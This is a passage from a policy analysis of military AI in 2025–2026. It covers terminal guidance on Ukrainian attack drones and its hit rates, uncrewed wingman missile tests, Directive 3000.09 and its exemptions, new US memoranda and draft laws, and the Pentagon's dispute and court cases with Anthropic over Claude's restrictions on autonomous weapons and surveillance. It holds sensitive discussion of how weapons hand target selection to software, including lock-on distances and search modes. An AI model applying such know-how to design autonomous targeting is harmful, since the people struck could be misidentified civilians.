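But officials set the limits of an automatic weapon in reviews, and the memo makes refusing harder than agreeing, because an official who refuses has to sign a justification and may have to answer to the Secretary's office. A quick review can also miss faults like those in the accidents above. Dhahran's clock error became serious only after days of continuous running, and the Gettysburg's IFF failed in combination with other systems at sea. One service's approval of a gun may be weak evidence of how it will behave when another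 service connects it to different radars.

The danger is probably greatest at bases inside the United States, where an intruding drone may belong to a careless hobbyist and many civilians are nearby. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who commands the task force, says in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* that some battlefield weapons are "just not well-suited" to the homeland, and he wants ones that cause little collateral damage. If a fast approval turns out to be wrong, a net or a jammer does less harm than a gun.

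For learned systems, the definition of a material change is important. A developer may retrain a classifier every few weeks as new drones appear, and each version can make different mistakes even though the gun looks the same. If retraining doesn't trigger a new safety review, a unit could be relying on an approval for software it no longer uses. Testing each new version on a fixed set of recorded flights, including helicopters, friendly drones and birds, would take hours, well within the ten days.

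## Flying and aiming at a target a person has chosen: drones and uncrewed wingmen

With some weapons, a person chooses the target and software does the flying, whereas an air-defence gun in automatic mode picks its own targets within limits set by its crew. In Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone marks a vehicle on the screen, and software flies the drone for the last few hundred metres. Software also does most of the flying for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany its fighters, but they may not launch a missile until a person gives the order. Under the American definitions, both the drones and the jets count as semi-autonomous, provided that a person actually selects each target.

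### Why pilots hand over the last stretch

The pilot of an FPV drone steers using its video but often loses the radio link close to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can delay the picture by two or three seconds, enough time for a lorry travelling at 36 kilometres an hour to move 20 to 30 metres.

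Terminal guidance lets a drone fly the last stretch to its target without a radio link. Russia and Ukraine have put more effort into the machine vision behind it since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

1. The pilot flies to the area and finds a target in the video.
2. The pilot marks it. When a Kyiv company called The Fourth Law demonstrated its TFL-1 module to CSIS, one switch put a red square round a moving lorry.
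3. Software follows the marked object from one video frame to the next, while a second program flies the drone towards it.
4. As long as the link lasts, the pilot can correct the aim. After that the drone finishes alone.

The tracker can follow a target without identifying it. It only has to distinguish the marked patch of the picture from its surroundings, which is much easier than recognising a military lorry. Its aim is rather coarse, so a drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest part.

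### Claimed and counted hit rates

According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures are estimates rather than measurements. People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, and some of those people sell the product. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, but that holds only if the original rate was near 20 percent. A rise from 10 percent to 70 would be sevenfold. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, so their success rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making ordinary pilots as good as the best ones, after less than a day's training.

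Actual counts are available from a few units and trials. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate in each case.

| Where | Drone | Hits | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian military intelligence unit, 2025 | FPV with TFL-1 | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, 2025 | FPV with TFL-1 | 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
| Ukrainian front | Helsing HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
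| German training area | Helsing HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 80–100% |
| US Army exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | Helsing HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |

UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів* relays the first two counts from Le Monde's interviews with soldiers. The intelligence officer with the perfect score described hitting vehicles parked behind a rock face, where radio could not reach. An ordinary drone would have hit almost nothing there. The Nemesis brigade's ten hits from 20 launches match its usual hit rate of 50 percent. Its soldiers do not know whether the other ten failed because of the cameras or because Russians shot the drones down. The brigade may also have tried the new drones on harder targets, so the guidance may still have helped.

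The HX-2, a larger drone from the German company Helsing, did far better on training grounds than at the front. The low front-line figure comes from a Ukrainian document described in Militarnyi's *WELT*, which cites the German newspaper's finding that most failures had technical causes, such as unstable video. According to DW, soldiers also complained that many of the drones were unfit to fly or crashed soon after take-off, which Helsing disputes. The perfect score comes from media reports of a secret comparative trial in Germany, summarised by UNITED24 Media. Axios reported the Lithuanian result, and a Helsing representative confirmed it to UNITED24 Media. Helsing claims hit rates at or near 100 percent in German, British and Kenyan tests, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

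All of these counts could be accurate. A range test mostly measures how well a drone aims once it has arrived, while a count at the front may include everything that goes wrong from take-off onwards. A commander deciding how many drones to send needs the count from the front.

The figures published in 2026 are no more reliable. The makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with the TFL-1 module, claim two to four times as many successful missions but give no details of how they tested this, according to Channel 24's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи*. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. The ministry counted hits, not the share of drones that hit, so the figure would also rise tenfold if units launched ten times as many guided drones.

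The ministry's trial that month is better evidence, because every company faced the same task. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes it. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits in three attempts earned a pass, and six of seven companies passed. If a drone's true hit rate is *p*, its chance of passing is

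3*p*² − 2*p*³,

so a drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one pass says little about any single product. Six passes out of seven say more. If all seven products had a true rate of 50 percent, a result that good would occur only about 6 percent of the time. The ministry does not mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic in the trial.

Nearly everyone who supplies these numbers benefits when they are high. Passing the trial earned a company a recommendation for procurement. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, all competing for the same buyers. The Fourth Law merged with its sister company, the camera maker Odd Systems, in December 2026 and wants to finance sensor factories on two continents. Tech.eu's *Fourth Law and Odd Systems merge as Ukraine's defencetech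 sector scales internationally* (2026) repeats the company's claims that its module increases success two- to fourfold while adding about 10 percent to the cost, and that more than 70 units use its autonomy in combat. The soldiers who buy a module have less reason to exaggerate its benefits, and their counts range from no visible gain to a very large one. Terminal guidance probably helps greatly where jamming or terrain breaks the link, and much less where a good pilot still has a clear picture.

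In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 percent of its total. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance, according to Breaking Defense. If half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The article describes the shift to AI guidance as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but that would also require five or six times as many drones.

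### Twenty seconds without a pilot

The Fourth Law's own attack drone gives the software control for about the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At an assumed 25 metres a second, that stretch takes

500 ÷ 25 = 20 seconds.

If the link fails just after lock-on, nobody can call the drone back during that time. A person walking covers nearly 30 metres in 20 seconds, and a car at 36 kilometres an hour covers 200. A car that was outside the picture when the pilot marked a fuel lorry may be next to the lorry when the drone arrives, and a tracker that only follows the lorry cannot detect the car.

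The danger grows with the distance at which the link fails. If civilian cars pass the lorry at random, once every five minutes on average, the chance that at least one passes in *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/300).

| Link fails at | Time without control | Chance that a car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m, the edge of a portable jammer's range | 10 s | 3% |
| 500 m | 20 s | 6% |
| 1,000 m, the longest lock-on claimed for the Kolibri | 40 s | 12% |

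The chance is close to zero on a stretch of front that civilians left long ago, but it is higher 20 to 40 kilometres behind the Russian line, where the intelligence unit with the ten hits attacks supply vehicles.

Artillery crews have faced a longer gap for over a century, because a shell fired at a distant target may be in the air for a minute and nobody can recall it. With terminal guidance, a drone pilot sees the target later and from much closer than a gunner does. A working link would be better still, since the pilot could steer the drone into an empty field at the last moment. The duty to call off an attack when the facts change applies only when doing so is feasible, so most precautions have to come before the pilot marks the target. The pilot can wait for a gap in the traffic, attack the lorry after it has left the village, or delay locking on until the drone is closer, at the risk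 of losing the link first.

### When the drone loses its target

Smoke, trees or a bridge can hide a vehicle from the tracker. The drone can then fly on to where it last saw the vehicle or search for it again. Searching again changes the person's decision from attacking a particular vehicle to attacking one that looks like it. Suppose the marked lorry drives into a wood and three similar lorries come out on the far side, two of them civilian. If the software cannot tell them apart and picks one at random, it has a two-in-three chance of picking a civilian one.

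Between following a mark and hunting freely there are several arrangements, and products on sale or in development already cover most of them.

| What the person supplies | What the software settles | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| A mark on a vehicle in live video | How to fly to it | The person |
| Confirmation of a vehicle that the software highlighted | Which vehicles to highlight | The person, on the software's advice |
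| A mark, and permission to find the vehicle again | Which vehicle in view is the marked one | The person, if the match is right |
| Coordinates and a description | Which object fits the description | The person, if the reported vehicle is still there |
| An area and a class of target | Which object to attack | The software |

The AURA AI module, which went on sale for the Kolibri in 2026, belongs in the second row. It draws rectangles around vehicles that the pilot might otherwise miss, and homes in on one after the pilot confirms the attack, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. The rectangles serve the same purpose as Maven's yellow boxes, but the pilot has seconds rather than minutes to examine them.

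It is less clear whether a person chooses the HX-2's target. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that the drone receives coordinates and a description such as "main battle tank in position", and that Helsing regards the operator as on the loop. If the drone destroys the tank that was described, a person has chosen that tank. But razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* gives a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 kilometres an hour, so the longest flight takes at least 27 minutes. In that time the tank can leave and another vehicle can take its place. If the drone then attacks whatever best fits the description, no person has chosen that vehicle. The same article reports that the HX-2 can search for and re-identify targets without a link. How closely a target must match the description and how far from the coordinates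 the drone may search therefore matter as much as the launch order.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which an operator guides the drone to the right area and it searches by itself if it loses contact. He warns that errors on a long flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Software that searches ten kilometres of road also has to classify every tractor, bus and lorry on it, which brings back the base-rate problem that produced Maven's false alarms.

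### Flying, tactics and the order to fire

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft divides the work between software and people at more points than an FPV drone does. Flight control software keeps the jet stable and carries out commands such as a turn or a climb. Separate mission software turns a task such as "search the area ahead of the formation" into routes, positions and sensor use. The Air Force connects the two through a standard interface that it owns, so it can replace one company's mission software without changing the flight control software. A person must order any weapon launch.

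The best-known experiments with software that manoeuvres a fighter took place before this programme's aircraft flew. In a 2020 DARPA contest, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. DARPA and the Air Force then installed programs trained with machine learning in the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt for experiments. The X-62A first flew under the programs' control in December 2022. In September 2023 it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

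These flights showed that a learned program can fly a real jet through hard maneuvers close to another one while following safety rules. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, which is fast for software that can crash an aircraft. DARPA did not publish who won, so the results don't show that software beats human pilots in the air. Nobody fired a weapon, and the opponent was a single aircraft agreed on beforehand, so the program never had to tell an enemy from a friend. Close dogfights are also rare in modern air combat, where pilots mostly fire missiles at aircraft they can't see.

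### Two missiles at digital targets

General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that both companies received production contracts in June 2026. Testers first flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles to see how it handled, then checked that an operator's commands reached the weapon correctly. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that the YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that exists only in software.

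New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that Anduril's software found the target, locked on and calculated the interception. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile. New Atlas calls the missile live, while an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. The accounts may differ because a missile without a warhead can still fly.

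In November, the YFQ-42A became the first such aircraft to launch a missile from an internal weapons bay, which helps it stay hard to see on radar. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights had tested whether the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. The November shot was also aimed at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

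Both tests are good evidence that a person's order reaches the aircraft and that the missile launches safely. They provide little evidence about identification, because the testers defined what the digital target was. The captain of the Gettysburg also had full authority over his missiles, and he fired on two friendly jets because he misidentified them. An operator who sees only a symbol on a screen, sent from an aircraft far beyond the horizon, could make the same mistake. A fighter pilot handling requests to fire from two uncrewed wingmen while flying her own jet would have even less time to question the symbol, and neither test put a person in that position.

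DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force's release on the July shot, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same release, General Dale White says the tests confirm that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person approves each shot and the computer then carries out the launch, as it did in July. But "parameters" could also mean an area, a period and a type of aircraft. A pilot might then approve shots at any fighter that crosses a certain line in the next two minutes, and the aircraft would select its targets much as an air-defence battery does in automatic mode.

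### A thousand dollars and thirty million

| | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Needed until the pilot marks the target | Needed to give the order to fire |
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes before lock-on; none after the link fails | Possibly minutes at long range, seconds once an enemy fires |
| Cost | $50–100 for the module, at most about a tenth of the drone's price | Roughly $25–30 million each in early Air Force estimates |
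| Ability to abort | Only while the link lasts | Until the missile leaves |

The difference in price affects how people use the two designs. A unit can accept losing FPV drones that cost perhaps a thousand dollars each, so it has little reason to pay for a second sensor or a more robust link. The Air Force requested $2.37 billion for its wingmen for fiscal 2027, and an aircraft in that class can carry several sensors and radios. It can also return with its missile if the operator is unsure, whereas a pilot who breaks off an FPV attack usually loses the drone.

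The radio link matters most. Ukrainian pilots adopted terminal guidance because jamming kept breaking their links, and the Air Force plans to send its wingmen into airspace where an enemy will jam them too. Under the stated rule, a jammed wingman can't fire, so an enemy could disarm it without shooting it down. That disadvantage will tempt planners to let pilots approve targets in advance. Planners could reduce it with better radios, or by keeping each wingman close enough to a crewed fighter for a short-range link.

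### Better aim and a small update

Supporters of guidance argue that accurate weapons spare civilians, and in its simplest form the argument is sound. A drone that misses its target still comes down somewhere, often with its explosive intact. CSIS reports that guided drones can do in one or two attempts what used to take eight or nine, so many fewer land in gardens and on roads.

What this does for civilians depends on how units use the improvement, as it did with the time that Maven saved. Suppose that a unit launches 100 drones. Pilots mark the wrong vehicle 5 percent of the time, and one miss in 100 hurts a civilian. (The hit rates fall within CSIS's ranges, and the other numbers are invented.)

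| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 15% | 75% |
| Misses that hurt a civilian | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Hits on a wrong vehicle | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Total harmful results | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Harmful results per hit | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Guidance halves the harm per hit, but total harm more than doubles because the unit now hits five times as many vehicles, including ones the pilot has misidentified. If the unit stopped at 15 hits, the number it achieved before guidance, it would need only 20 drones and would cause half the original harm. Accurate aim protects civilians from misses but not from a pilot who mistakes their car for a military vehicle.

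The counterargument is that little separates a drone that follows a target a person has marked from one that finds its own. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that simple image-recognition tools let software navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. In 2025 CSIS described his company's plans, which start with terminal guidance, move on to automatic targeting and end with flights in which the pilot only launches the drone and marks a point on a map. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, already sells software that recognises soldiers, tanks and civilian cars, and CSIS reports that operators can also order it to find and destroy targets within a set zone. Software that recognises a civilian car could use that label to avoid the car or to attack it, depending on a setting that nobody can see from outside the drone.

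However, new software will not make a cheap drone good at choosing targets. A soldier in the Nemesis brigade says that TFL-1 aims very well at vehicles but struggles to lock on to a person, and distinguishing a soldier from a farmer is harder still. Poor reliability deters commanders who care about hitting the wrong target, but less so when they are desperate or believe that only enemies are in the area. Ukrainian policy is a second restraint, since the defence ministry insists that a person decides on every strike. But CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define an autonomous weapon. The published description of the September trial also leaves some doubt about who marked the vehicle, because LB.ua says the drone had to lock on to it "independently".

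Azhnyuk defends the technology by comparing it to fire and steel, which people have used for good and bad, and says that a human ultimately decides how to use a tool. A person does decide to turn on a drone's search mode, but it's possible that nobody has looked at the vehicle the drone then attacks. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose forces depend on these weapons, has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

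Manufacturers could make it harder to switch a drone by accident from tracking a target to choosing one. The VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian guidance system, already needs a code before each mission to activate its targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it. If any search mode needed a separate code, held by an officer who had to record the area and time, there would at least be a record of who had let the drone choose the target.

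## Who sets the limits: the US directive, supplier contracts and treaty talks

A rule requiring a separate code for a drone's search mode could come from the state that buys the drone, the company that supplies the software, or a treaty. In 2026 the US government ordered a rewrite of its own rules, the Pentagon fought a supplier in court over contract terms, and governments in Geneva argued about whether to negotiate a treaty. All these efforts focus on weapons that choose their own targets, and much less on software that recommends targets to a person.

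### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the source of the definitions of weapon autonomy used so far. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports.

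The best-known condition is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a government paper from 2018, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A captain who switches a gun to automatic for ten minutes on an empty sea has probably exercised enough judgment, but might not have if the ship were beside a busy airport. This flexibility lets one rule cover very different weapons, but makes it hard to prove that any particular design breaks the rule.

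The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is more concrete about testing. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to break off. The controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. If machine learning changes how a system operates, testers must examine it again.

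Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, in addition to the usual tests and legal reviews.

1. Before formal development begins, three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before the weapon goes into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
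3. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, and so falls outside the earlier approval, it must go through both steps again.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

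### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, but only if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. A drone that can only follow a vehicle its pilot has marked is exempt. A drone that also has a search mode needs approval, even if its crews never intend to use that mode.

The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, and non-lethal means such as jamming used against equipment. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need approval to use it in other ways.

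The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because crews have only seconds to stop a missile and the Pentagon has decades of experience with such weapons. But exempt weapons are not necessarily safe, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

The table applies the 2023 text to systems like those in earlier sections, on the assumption that American forces use them.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
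|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or planning tool | No | No |
| Software that ranks targets for a person to approve | No, unless it is part of a weapon | No |
| Unarmed supply robot | No | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at missiles | Yes | No, because it is a supervised defence |
| Drone that follows a vehicle marked by its pilot | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a search mode | Yes | Yes |
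| Uncrewed jet that can fire only at targets a person has selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Uncrewed jet that can attack any fighter in an approved area | Yes | Yes |

### The gap for software that recommends

The second row of the table follows from the directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons. An American version of Lavender would not need the directive's senior review, tests against an adaptive enemy or clear controls.

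Other rules would still apply. The law of armed conflict covers every strike, and the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover all its AI systems. One principle requires staff to have an appropriate understanding of a system's methods and data sources. Another requires testing within the system's defined uses. But the principles do not name anyone who must approve a target-ranking tool before staff use it.

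The exclusion of advisory software is defensible because a person decides on each recommendation and armed forces already have procedures for approving strikes. If every advisory tool had to go to three of the department's busiest officials, useful tools would wait months and the officials would have less time to review weapons. This argument is convincing for chatbots and repair forecasts, but much less so for software that nominates people or buildings as targets. It depends on a person making a careful decision, which a reviewer with 20 seconds or an outdated record may not be able to do.

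Some people want to close the gap. In June 2026, Democratic senator Gallego asked Hegseth how the revised directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. A narrower solution would require approval only for tools that nominate targets.

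By contrast, the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 policy, published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It requires the organisations concerned to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, so someone is answerable for a tool that ranks targets. The drawback is that the same policy has to suit both payroll software and missiles, so its success depends heavily on how well officials grade the risks.

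### New doctrine and a missed deadline

The US military's targeting doctrine, which covers the process from finding a target to striking it, does deal with recommendations. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News, which obtained the document, reports that it describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also says that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

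These passages are in a chapter about the future, and doctrine does not approve weapons. The document warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. Still, officers learn from doctrine what their superiors expect, and this document prepares them to move from approving actions to watching them.

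A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the department has also claimed that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human in the loop. The directive does not ensure this, because a commander can exercise the judgment it requires before activating a weapon.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews afterwards. Its main aim is faster adoption, but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the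 loop could meet that standard without approving any individual attack.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In early December, the 2023 directive still appeared to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but it would still have to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The same memorandum ordered a general policy on the use of AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. That policy could matter more for Maven than the directive does, because it covers all kinds of AI systems. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

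### What Congress has enacted

Congress has set three reporting requirements in its annual defence acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to explain changes to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notification of any waiver. These requirements help Congress learn what the Pentagon has decided, but they do not forbid any weapon or set a minimum standard for human review.

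The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the 2027 act would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising its own directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene, manual fallback controls and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses.

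The required records would be particularly useful after an accident. In a case like Minab, they could help establish whether software had ranked the target. The draft deals with military AI as well as weapons, but whether a tool like Maven would need such records depends on which systems the final law covers. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. Both chambers must agree on the final act, so these provisions could change or be dropped.

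### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply all the forces with drones and robots. The team preparing it, Project Agincourt, must propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

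The command is still a plan. Vincent writes that it requires authorisation from Congress, whereas National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a command under existing law but may need legislation to give it the buying powers Hegseth wants. The Senate would also have to confirm the commander. The project's leaders suggest that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth delegate powers he already has.

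Nothing announced so far exempts the new command from Directive 3000.09. But the command is meant to get equipment into service quickly, as is the counter-drone memo, which treats delay as a risk. The Senate committee's draft would give a similar command its own authority for operational testing. That command's testers may find it hard to reject a weapon their commander has promised to deliver, so an independent office should be able to repeat their tests.

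### Anthropic's two restrictions

A supplier can limit military use of its model by contract or by how it trains the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified government networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises press reports that Anthropic then asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and that officials began to worry the company might object to some operations. The Pentagon asked its suppliers to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax its usual terms but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

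Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he did not accept having current AI control them. A company that trains a model is also well placed to know how it fails. A promise to stay within the law would not resolve the concern, because American law allows fully autonomous weapons. On this view, Anthropic stated openly what it would not sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

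The Pentagon argues that an elected government should direct the armed forces, not an unelected software company. It also argues that a supplier knows too little about a secret operation to judge it well. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to remember which model might refuse which task, possibly in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon can add that Directive 3000.09 already requires testing and senior approval, so a model that could not do the job should not win approval.

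That last point is central to the weapons dispute. If the official review is strict and stays strict, Anthropic's restriction on weapons adds little. But the deputy secretary can waive the review, and the president ordered a rewrite of the directive three months after the dispute became public. A supplier that doubts the state's safeguards has reason to want its own, though the Pentagon has reason to fear that the supplier will apply a restriction more widely than it first promised.

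The restriction was also narrower than the public argument suggested. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model into an autonomous weapon. In Maven, Claude was reportedly used to advise people, including by ranking targets, and the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover that use. The Pentagon could have accepted both of Anthropic's conditions and continued that work.

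### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In March the Pentagon did so under two laws. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

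The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the law in that case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and that the court found this description did not fit a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

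On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not the company's public statements.

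Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should carry a meaning similar to the words about sabotage and malice that precede it in the law. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could cover ordinary commercial practices, such as sending software updates or cutting off a customer who has not paid.

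The Pentagon's worry about dependence is easier to defend than this broad definition. No commander wants a supplier to be able to disable a system during a battle, and NSPM-11 now requires agencies to rule that out. But the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority relied instead on training, possible updates and earlier refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. A restriction that both sides know about before they sign is much less dangerous than a hidden way to disable the system, because planners can choose another model in advance.

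The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon needed only one valid designation to exclude Claude, and for now it has one. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

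### The terms other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the ban. The wording it published allows all lawful purposes but rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction may rule out very little, since Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and not human control. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard a few days earlier.

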